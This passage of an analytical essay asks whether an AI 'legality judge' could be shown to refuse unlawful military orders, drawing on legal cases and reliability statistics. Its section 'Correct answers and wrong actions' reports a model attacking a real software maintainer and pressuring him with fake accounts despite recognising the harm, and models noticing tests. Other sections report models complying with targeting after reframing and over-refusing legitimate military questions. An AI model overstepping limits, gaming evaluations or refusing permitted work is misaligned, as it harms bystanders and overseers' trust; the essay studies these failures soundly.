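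This would simplify the machine's task, but someone would still have to say where reasonable judgment ends. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute interprets the experiment as showing no agreement on that limit either. Cohen would therefore focus on the procedures an army follows to examine the risk before an attack and investigate the harm afterward. A machine could check that officers had completed the required steps, much as it could check a lawyer's signature.

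Some military manuals include maximum ratios of civilian deaths to military gain, according to JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL's Proportionality Rule* (2025). A machine could apply such a ratio consistently, but its error rate would then measure how well it followed that army's policy. The same decisions would have a different error rate under another army's ratio.

### Officers who refused the Iraq war

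Countries also differ on which orders a soldier may refuse, and German soldiers have wider grounds than American ones. According to Grimal and Pollard, Germany requires an order to respect human dignity and to be "of use for service". The United States has a rule similar to the second requirement, since the handbook for American military judges, which Maurer quotes, treats an order as illegal if its only purpose is private. The two countries differ more in how their courts respond to an officer's moral and legal doubts, as two refusals over the Iraq war show.

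First Lieutenant Ehren Watada of the US Army refused to deploy to Iraq with his brigade in June 2006. He said the war was illegal and that taking part would make him a party to war crimes, and he offered to serve in Afghanistan instead. The judge at his court-martial ruled that the legality of the war was a political question outside the court's power and barred Watada from arguing that the war was illegal. The trial ended in a mistrial in February 2007 because of a dispute over what Watada had admitted in a pretrial agreement. A federal judge then blocked a retrial on the main charge, and the Army discharged him in 2009 without any court having ruled on his argument.

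In 2003, Major Florian Pfaff of the German army refused to keep working on a military software project because he feared it would support the Iraq war. A lower court demoted him to captain. In June 2005, Germany's Federal Administrative Court, the court that asked soldiers for a "thinking" obedience, acquitted him and restored his rank. The judges discussed at length their serious legal doubts about the war and Germany's support for it, but based the acquittal on his constitutional right to freedom of conscience.

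The American court would not hear the legal objection, while the German court took it seriously without having to decide whether the war was illegal. At a British court-martial in 2006, the judge ruled that British forces were lawfully in Iraq by 2005, when Flight Lieutenant Malcolm Kendall-Smith, an air force doctor, refused to go there. The court sentenced him to eight months in prison.

The designers of an AI judge used by several allies would have to decide whether it should consider the legality of a war at all. The German ruling would be little help because a machine has no constitutional freedom of conscience. The designers would have to choose one country's approach, or give each country a different version and accept that the versions could give different answers about the same order.

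### The memoranda on torture

The official view of what is lawful can also change within one country. On August 1, 2002, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, told the White House that physical pain counted as torture only if it matched the pain of serious injury, "such as organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death". In a second memorandum the same day, the office told the CIA that it could lawfully use waterboarding, which makes a person feel that they are drowning, on a prisoner named Abu Zubaydah.

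The office withdrew the first memorandum in 2004 after someone leaked it. The replacement defined torture more broadly, but in a footnote the office stood by its earlier conclusions about particular methods. In January 2009 President Obama ordered officials to stop relying on these opinions, and he later called waterboarding torture. His administration promised not to prosecute interrogators who had relied on the advice in good faith.

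Suppose an AI had refused an order to waterboard Abu Zubaydah in August 2002. It would have been wrong to refuse by the US government's standard at the time, but right by the standard the government held in 2009. Neither the treaty against torture nor the core wording of the American statute had changed between those dates. A developer who trained the AI on the government's legal opinions at the time of the order would have taught it that the order was lawful.

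### The World Court on nuclear weapons

Even a court with time to study a question may not answer it. In 1996 the International Court of Justice gave the UN General Assembly an advisory opinion on whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. All 14 judges agreed that any use would have to comply with the law of armed conflict. They split seven to seven on what this meant in practice, and the court president's casting vote broke the tie.

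The court held that using nuclear weapons would "generally" be contrary to the law of armed conflict. But it could not "conclude definitively" whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defense, when a state's survival is at stake. Three of the seven judges who voted against this conclusion thought nuclear weapons were unlawful in all circumstances. Others objected that a court should not leave such a question unanswered.

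A president might be most likely to give a launch order in the case the opinion leaves unresolved. Nobody could use the opinion to determine whether an AI judge was right to refuse that order or let it through.

### The boat strike of September 2, 2025

On September 2, 2025, American forces fired on a boat in the Caribbean that they suspected of carrying drugs. Two men survived and climbed onto the overturned hull. According to Just Security's *The Law on Targeting Shipwrecked Drug Traffickers*, the forces fired again 41 minutes later and killed them.

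Turse (2025) reports in *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* that the commander, Admiral Frank Bradley, asked his senior legal adviser for guidance between the first and second strikes. A lawmaker familiar with a classified briefing said Bradley had told Congress that the adviser considered a second strike lawful and that nobody in the room objected. The advice is not public. The survivors had waved their arms, but an official familiar with Bradley's thinking said Bradley did not see this as a "two-arm surrender".

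PBS News' *What the law says about killing survivors of a boat strike* (2025) reports legal experts' view that a second strike on the survivors would have been a crime. The ban on attacking helpless survivors would apply even if the United States was at war with the cartels, as the administration claims, and shipwrecked people do not have to surrender to be protected. If there was no armed conflict, as Just Security argues, the first strike was unlawful too.

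The administration's full legal argument is secret. Government officials told The Intercept (2025) that a classified opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel treats the drugs themselves as lawful military targets, because their sale funds cartels that the administration says are fighting the United States. The officials said the opinion was also meant to shield service members from prosecution. Under this theory, if the second strike targeted the remaining cargo, a government lawyer could describe the two deaths as incidental harm and apply the proportionality test instead of the ban on attacking survivors. Critics would answer that the men were obviously helpless and that sinking a wreck brought little military advantage.

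Later official findings have not settled the legal question. In August 2026 the Pentagon reported that the boat strikes had killed no civilians. Government officials quoted in Turse's *Total Whitewash* (2026) called that conclusion "sickening" and a "joke". Even if it were correct, it would not make the second strike lawful, because the rule protecting shipwrecked people also covers enemy fighters. Project On Government Oversight's *One Year and 227 Deaths Later, the Public Still Doesn't Have Answers* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has refused to release video of one strike that allegedly shows American forces killing survivors. No court appears to have ruled on whether the September 2 strike was lawful. The campaign continues, and a strike on November 30, 2026, killed six people, according to Ceder's *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (2026).

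### A statutory definition

Maurer drafted his definition of an unlawful order after these strikes. An order would be unlawful if it met any one of five conditions:

1. It directs a crime or a violation of any other American law or treaty.
2. It conflicts with the legal rights of the person receiving it.
3. It exceeds the authority of the person giving it.
4. It is contrary to the Constitution.
5. It is not "clear, specific, and narrowly drawn" to achieve a valid military purpose.

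The proposal would also create an offense of knowingly or recklessly giving an unlawful order. Current law can punish a soldier for a crime committed under orders but has no separate offense of failing to disobey. Maurer would make that failure a dereliction of duty. Troops could still presume that an order was lawful, but not solely because the sender had a high rank, the task was routine or they trusted the commander. Those with serious doubts would have to take reasonable steps to check, such as asking a military lawyer when practicable.

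Eugene Fidell, an expert on military justice, took the opposite view in 2020. He thought the law was probably as clear as it could be, given how unpredictable military operations are, and that soldiers with serious doubts should seek legal advice unless they had to act immediately. Maurer does not expect President Trump to sign the changes.

The definition would give an AI judge a checklist and help with orders that plainly exceed someone's authority, but it would not resolve the dispute over the boats. Whether the order to attack them directed a crime depends on whether there was an armed conflict, and the first condition leaves that question to the same lawyers. The fifth condition might add disputes, because people can disagree about whether an order is "narrowly drawn". Maurer's rule about presumptions would also be useful for a machine, since a model trained on past orders might learn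 to treat high rank and routine as signs that an order is lawful.

### Choosing who supplies the right answers

Before measuring errors, developers therefore have to choose a reference standard, meaning the source of the answers that count as correct. The table shows how three choices would classify the second boat strike:

| Reference standard | Likely classification | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
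| The commander's legal adviser, as reported | Lawful, so refusing would be a false refusal | The government under review chooses its own lawyers |
| A later court | Unknown | A court may take years or decline to answer |
| A panel of outside experts | Unlawful, so carrying out the order would be wrongful compliance | The result can depend on who is on the panel |

The argument for using government lawyers is that an army needs one legal position. The executive branch generally treats opinions from the Office of Legal Counsel as binding, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Court Hears Arguments on Releasing Memo*. But a machine that matched those opinions perfectly could not detect an illegal policy that the office had approved. Officials can also replace the lawyers who advise them. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired the top lawyers of the Army and Air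 Force, whom he had described as potential "roadblocks", as Maurer recounts.

Outside experts are more independent, and their reasoning can be public. Maurer wrote a mock legal review of the boat campaign for a group of former military lawyers, as if advising a commander before the strikes. Anyone can read it, while the government's opinion remains secret. But outsiders may lack classified facts, and they have no authority over the armed forces.

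Disagreement within a panel also limits how low an error rate can go. Suppose experts agree on 990 of 1,000 orders and split six to four on the other ten. If testers compare each of the machine's decisions with the answer of one randomly chosen expert, even the best possible machine will differ from that expert on an average of

10 × 0.4 = 4

orders in 1,000. That is 4,000 times a one-in-a-million limit, and better training cannot reduce it.

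Testers could use the majority's answer instead, but a different panel might reach a different one. If 60 percent of all qualified experts think an order is unlawful, the chance that a random panel of five has a majority calling it lawful is

0.4^5 + 5 × 0.6 × 0.4^4 + 10 × 0.6^2 × 0.4^3 ≈ 0.32.

About one panel in three would therefore mark the opposite answer as correct. A larger panel would reduce this risk, but someone would still have to choose which countries' experts to include.

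Leaving disputed orders out of the test would solve the scoring problem, as long as the machine also refers such orders to a human when it is deployed. Otherwise the published error rate would cover only easy cases, even though the machine would also decide hard ones.

### Agreement on extreme cases

Supporters of an AI judge can reply that it would be worth having even if it left close cases unresolved and refused only the orders that almost every lawyer would call criminal. Statman similarly says that everyone recognizes the intentional killing of civilians as murder, but that matters are less clear when an attack on a military target also kills civilians.

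The claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. In the proportionality experiment, experts understood the rule and responded to relevant facts, which suggests that their answers would converge if the expected harm were large enough. Convictions like those over My Lai and the *Peleus* also support the claim. But as the law professor Mark Osiel points out, in a passage Maurer quotes, prosecutors tend to bring only the easiest cases, so these convictions make agreement seem more common than it is.

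In a survey of more than 700 American paratroopers in the late 1970s, those most committed to the military were the most likely to support obeying legal orders, even immoral ones, but not definitely illegal orders such as those to commit war crimes. The survey stated which orders were illegal, so it did not test whether the paratroopers could recognize an illegal order themselves. Maurer says nobody has studied how service members who are not lawyers decide whether an order is lawful.

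The boat strikes provide evidence both for and against agreement among legal experts. Most outside experts considered the campaign illegal, and Maurer counts only one or two exceptions among the commentators. But a military lawyer reportedly approved the second strike, even though the Defense Department's manual gives firing on the shipwrecked as its example of a clearly illegal order.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give the same orders and facts to military lawyers, judges and academics from several countries, including lawyers who advise the governments giving such orders, and count how many orders everyone classified the same way. Nobody appears to have done this, so it is unknown for what share of real orders experts would agree on the right answer for an AI judge to give.

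## Whether a very low error rate could be demonstrated

If a military settled the disagreement among experts by choosing one panel and accepting its majority verdict on every test order, developers could count an AI judge's errors. To match the nuclear engineers' accident limit, they would have to show that the judge errs no more than once in a million orders.

### Three million faultless cases

If a judge errs on each order with probability p, and one error does not make another more likely, the chance that it gets through n test orders without an error is (1 − p)^n. Testers usually want 95 percent confidence in a limit, so they look for the error rate at which a clean result would happen only 5 percent of the time:

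(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, np is about 3, and the upper limit on the error rate is

p ≈ 3/n.

A judge that makes no errors on 1,000 orders could still have an error rate of three in 1,000. Showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million orders without an error. If the judge makes one error, the testers need about 4.7 million orders in total.

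Wrongful compliance and false refusal need separate tests. A judge can wrongly comply only with an unlawful order, so three million of the test orders have to be unlawful. If one real order in 100 is unlawful, a test using only real orders would need 300 million. At 1,000 a day, the rate at which AI systems reportedly generated targets in Iran, collecting them would take more than 800 years. Testers would therefore have to invent most of their cases, and the 3/n limit would apply to real orders only if the invented ones closely resembled them and included each kind in the right proportion.

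Somebody also has to decide the right answer for each test order. A military lawyer who reviews ten strikes per shift would need 300,000 shifts, or about 1,200 years of work, to judge three million orders. If a panel of five each judged every order, that would take about 6,000 years of work in total. A rich country could pay for that, but if the panel made a mistake once in 1,000 orders, a perfect machine would appear to make 3,000 errors. The testers could recheck every order on which the machine and the panel differed, but they would still miss any order that both got wrong.

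### What testing can certify in software

Aircraft engineers have faced the same problem. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published in 1993 by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a flight control system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. Running one copy until its first expected failure would take more than a million years, and running 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. Finding and fixing bugs along the way would not save enough time. Extrapolating from six experimental programs, Butler and Finelli estimated that reaching the last bug that mattered would take at least 45,000 years.

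Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). They argued that an observer with no prior opinion who sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000. Much greater confidence has to come from knowledge an observer had before the test.

The nuclear engineers had knowledge of that kind. Engineers can often test a physical part under more stress than it will ever meet and infer that it will survive milder conditions. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this inference usually can't be made for software, because software fails on specific combinations of inputs that aren't obvious. A legality judge that handles a complicated siege correctly might still fail on a simple order with an unusual phrase.

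Correcting one error can introduce a worse one, so Littlewood and Strigini would want a long failure-free run after every fix. Each retrained version of an AI judge would likewise need new tests before anyone could rely on the old error rate.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls from over a million years to 16 months. Many legality judges would qualify, because commanders issue far fewer orders than a flight computer receives readings. Even if an AI needed 30 seconds per order, 1,000 copies could judge three million orders in 25 hours.

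Littlewood and Strigini agreed in their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. They expected doubt to shift to other things, such as the "test oracle", the means of deciding whether each answer is right. For a legality judge, the oracle is the expert panel. They also denied having set a universal limit on how low a failure rate testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on the system and the evidence.

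In response to the 1993 papers, some engineers refuse to attach probabilities to design faults at all. Others argue that regulators are right to approve aircraft software for following good development practices, since nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini answer that good practice does not guarantee an extremely reliable product, and that a low-confidence estimate is still useful to whoever must decide whether to accept the risk. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while acknowledging how hard it is to demonstrate extreme reliability that way.

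### Two judges with related errors

Weapon designers avoided most of this testing by multiplying the failure rates of separate barriers. An armed force could try the same with two AI judges and let a strike proceed only if both approved. If each judge wrongly approves one unlawful order in 1,000, and their errors are unrelated, the pair wrongly approves one in a million, and demonstrating each judge's error rate takes only about 3,000 test cases without an error. If the second judge repeats a tenth of the first one's errors, the pair wrongly approves one in 10,000.

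The arrangement also increases false refusals, because either judge can block a strike. Two judges that each wrongly refuse one lawful order in 1,000 would together refuse almost two in 1,000 if their errors were unrelated.

Judges can fail together even if different teams built them from different data, because some cases are harder than others. Imagine that 1 percent of unlawful orders are so well disguised that each judge misses one in ten of them, and that every judge catches all other unlawful orders. Each judge's overall error rate is 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. If two judges don't influence each other, both miss the same order with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. This is a hundred times the one in a million expected if their errors were unrelated.

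An experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, found such joint failures in ordinary software. The researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of seven inputs in 10,000, and they failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, nevertheless find clear evidence that using several versions improves reliability somewhat over a single one.

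Correlation expresses how closely errors are related, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. If each judge errs with probability p and the correlation is r, the chance that both err is

p² + r × p × (1 − p).

With p at one in 1,000, a correlation of 0.001 doubles the joint error rate to about two in a million, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to about one in 10,000. Testers would need many tests to confirm that the correlation is low enough. Butler and Finelli explain that showing that two versions almost never fail together takes as much testing as showing that a single system almost never fails. Any conclusion drawn from the two sets of 3,000 tests would therefore depend on an assumption that would take millions of tests to check.

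### How often language models fail together

Models from different companies, like copies of one model, can make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that their errors overlap heavily. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choices. Two models with no publicly stated connection were both wrong on about 22 percent of the questions and gave the same answer to nearly all of those.

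Agreement was higher between models that came from the same company, shared an underlying design, or were more accurate. Choosing the two most accurate judges might therefore mean choosing two that make similar mistakes. But these figures do not directly give the joint error rate. A legality judge that can only approve or refuse has just one way to be wrong about an order, so two wrong judges always agree. The joint error rate depends instead on how often the second judge errs when the first one has.

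A test on Colombian law comes closer. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. The best model answered 90.5 percent correctly and the worst 57.7 percent. All 15 failed together on 1.6 percent of the questions, or about one in 60. Even if every model had been as weak as the worst one, unrelated errors would have made all 15 fail together with probability

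0.423^15 ≈ 0.0000025,

or about once in 400,000 questions. Taking a majority vote did not help either, since the vote was right 84.3 percent of the time, less often than the best model alone.

Some of these shared failures may have occurred because the models had no internet access and couldn't look up recent rulings. A few of the official answers may also be wrong, because a single expert reviewed most areas of law. Better sources would correct the errors caused by missing rulings in all the models, but an outdated military database would cause the same errors in all of them.

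People's errors are less correlated than AI models' errors, at least in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models from different companies on 568 forecasting questions. It cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These correlations describe how far forecasts missed, so they do not apply directly to yes-or-no legal verdicts. But if two lawyers each erred once in 1,000 orders and their errors had a correlation of 0.1, the pair would fall just as far short of one in a million as the two AI judges.

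### Tests on law and military requests

No one appears to have published a test that gives language models thousands of military orders with the relevant facts and compares their verdicts with those of an expert panel. Each existing test covers part of that task.

One part is knowing the law. When Manrique and colleagues asked for written answers instead of multiple-choice ones, no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness. Only 53 percent of the numbered legal provisions the models cited were correct, though the best model, GPT-5.4, reached 90 percent. The automatic scoring was harsher than human experts, rating 9 percent of a sample of answers useful to a practicing lawyer, while the experts rated 42 percent useful. Newer models with access to legal texts would probably do better. A more lasting problem is that how relevant an answer sounded was almost unrelated to whether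 it was correct, so a commander could not judge a refusal by how well the machine explained it.

Judging legality also involves noticing, without being asked, that a task may be unlawful. *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (November 2026), by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, describes three exercises. In the first, models marked targets in drone images of soldiers, civilians, journalists and medics on a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine. In the second, they reported whether people were visible below a drone. When they reported people, strikes followed, and the models then saw images of the results. The third used real satellite images of the area around the bombed school in Minab.

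The exercises covered 14 models from eight developers (EconoTimes, 2026, *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests*). About half identified targets as soon as the testers asked (Terrill, 2026, *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*). In the drone images, models often marked civilians, ambulances and soldiers who were surrendering or unable to fight. Many marked the school in Minab. Most continued the survey after seeing casualties. Many models that refused at first complied when the testers reframed the task.

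Vals AI did not test targeting accuracy or compliance with the law of armed conflict, and most of the drone images were artificial. Nobody asked the models whether an attack would be lawful, and they typically refuse to make a strike decision outright. The results are therefore poor evidence of how well a model would judge legality, but better evidence that a model doing a narrow targeting job will not reliably judge it on its own initiative. Opinio Juris had raised a related concern in August, arguing that AI companies' "red lines" on fully autonomous weapons draw attention away from the tools that help people select targets.

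The effect of framing also undermines the 3/n rule. The rule assumes that tests and real use draw on the same mix of cases, but a commander who wants approval for an unlawful strike can keep rewording the request until the model approves it. A model might refuse 999 of 1,000 random wordings and still approve the one the commander finds.

Models also make the opposite error. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of military questions and reports that current models refuse many legitimate ones. This supports the Pentagon's complaint about unnecessary refusals. Together with the Vals exercises, it suggests that today's models refuse partly because of how a request sounds, whereas a model judging the legality of a strike would have to respond to what the strike would do.

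*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* puts language models in charge of simulated military decisions. Such simulations test how a model acts rather than what it knows about the law, and the two can differ widely.

### Correct answers and wrong actions

A model can recognize that an action is wrong and take it anyway. The clearest evidence comes from an accident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, the institute gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. The model attacked a real, unrelated software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions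 affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs. The safeguards Anthropic normally applies against hacking were off for the test.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated replay of the situation. The researchers took the model's own summary of its work and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They either let the model continue or asked it directly about the attack. With about four pieces of evidence, it said more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16, it still attacked in every run they observed. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

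Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where their answers indicated that an attack would harm real people. This mismatch between answers and actions depended partly on the wording of the question, and it was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

The same team then ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider:

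| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
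| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Two models had perfect scores, but GPT-5.5 held back mainly because it met or expected practical difficulties. It might have attacked in an easier scenario. By the 3/n rule, even a model that held back for the right reason in 300 runs could attack in up to 1 percent of similar cases.

The newer Anthropic models behaved much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that someone was testing their conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behavior and how much from recognizing the test. GPT-6 Astra concluded in 89 percent of its runs that the responses it received were fabricated, so it might act differently in a real setting. If a legality judge can tell a test from a real order, three million faultless tests may not show how it would handle real orders.

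All of these experiments involved hacking, so they do not show how a model would treat an order to strike. But they suggest that engineers could keep the legality judge separate from any AI that plans or carries out the mission, and give the judge no goal except a correct verdict. Mythos 5 was trying to complete a difficult task, and the researchers suspect this biased its reasoning, because its faulty arguments always favored continuing. Separating the judge might narrow the gap without removing it, since Mythos 5 also gave faulty reasons when the researchers simply asked it whether the maintainer was real. And even a correct verdict would not prevent an unlawful strike if the mission AI could act without the judge's approval.

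### Computer-checked proof

Mathematical proof can cover every case without testing each one. A proof that a coded lock meets its specification would establish that, for every possible code c and every number k of earlier wrong tries,

the lock opens exactly when c is the stored code and k is below the limit.

A computer can check each step of such a proof, which would cover all trillion codes of a 12-digit lock.

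Littlewood and Strigini raised two objections to relying on proof. The proof may contain a mistake, though they expected better techniques to make this much rarer. More basically, a proof concerns a formal description of a device and its surroundings, and the description may leave something out. A proof about the lock's software would not cover a thief who cuts through the casing. In 2011 they complained that nobody was recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false in practice.

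For a legality judge, the equivalent specification would be that for every order m, state of the world w and body of information i,

the judge refuses exactly when L(m, w, i) = unlawful.

Nobody can prove that a machine's legality judgments match the law, because nobody has fully specified the law in formal terms, and standards such as proportionality have no agreed formula. If developers substituted their own formula, they could prove that the machine follows it, but not that the formula matches the law. Even the rule "never approve an attack on a working school" would need a formal definition of how a school appears in satellite images.

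Proof would be more useful for the software around the judge. Engineers could try to prove that this software never releases a weapon without the judge's approval, or that a late refusal always overrides an earlier approval. They could also try to prove that it always enforces a fixed rule, such as a minimum distance from every site on a no-strike list.

A simple check of this kind could also strengthen a complex judge. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini suggested that evidence of careful engineering is best understood as evidence that a program has no faults at all. Say an AI judge misses one in 1,000 of the strikes that come too close to a listed site, and there is a 1 percent chance that the separate distance check contains any fault. The chance that both let such a strike through is then at most

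1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000.

Multiplying the two probabilities is safer here than with two AI judges, because the order that arrives does not affect whether the distance check contains a fault. The result applies only to strikes near listed sites, and only if both systems have the right coordinates.

### Beating human judgment

The strongest reply to all this is that an AI judge needs only to make fewer serious errors than the people who now judge orders, not to reach an error rate of one in a million. Littlewood and Strigini accepted this kind of argument in 1993 for robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. Human review of strikes fails too, as it did at Kunduz and Minab. But no one has published the rate at which military lawyers or commanders misjudge orders, so nobody knows what error rate an AI judge would have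 to beat.

Researchers could measure both rates in one experiment. They would give military lawyers and the AI the same orders, intelligence and realistic deadlines. A panel with more time and information would decide the right answers before seeing any verdicts. The researchers would count wrongful compliance and false refusal separately, since the AI could beat the lawyers on one by doing worse on the other.

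This comparison would need far fewer cases than a test for one in a million. Assume that lawyers wrongly approve 1 percent of unlawful orders and the machine 0.5 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the number of unlawful orders each must judge is about

7.85 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) / (0.01 − 0.005)² ≈ 4,700.

Testing for false refusals would require a similar number of lawful orders. At ten orders per shift, one lawyer would need 940 shifts to judge both sets, and a group of 20 would need about ten weeks. However, lawyers might be unusually alert in a test where half the orders are unlawful. If only one order in 100 were unlawful, as in the earlier example, a test with 4,700 unlawful orders would require 470,000 orders in total, or 47,000 shifts.

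The experiment should include a third group, lawyers who see the AI's verdict before giving their own. They might catch its mistakes, or they might defer to it and examine the orders less carefully. Some orders should come from a team trying to deceive both the lawyers and the AI, because an average over honest orders would hide a weakness to clever wording. The AI should also take part in complete simulated missions, because a model's actions can differ from its answers. The lawyers should take part in them too, because refusing to approve a superior's strike is easier in an exercise than in a war.

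After that, an army could run the machine alongside real legal reviews without letting it block any orders. A panel would later examine every order on which the machine's result differed from the lawyers' judgment. It would also examine a random sample of the orders on which the two matched, to find errors they shared.

A model with a lower average error rate than human lawyers could still repeat the same mistake at many posts. Suppose 100 lawyers, each at a different post, independently have a 1 percent chance of misreading a new rule. On average, one of them will misread it. If one model serves all 100 posts and has a 0.5 percent chance of misreading the rule, the expected number of posts in error is half as large, but any misreading affects all 100. The comparison should therefore include the worst plausible case as well as the average.

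For conventional strikes, an army could gather this evidence within a few years. It could not do so for nuclear orders, because the United States has not used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Researchers could compare only exercises, and both the officers and the machine might detect that no missile would be launched.
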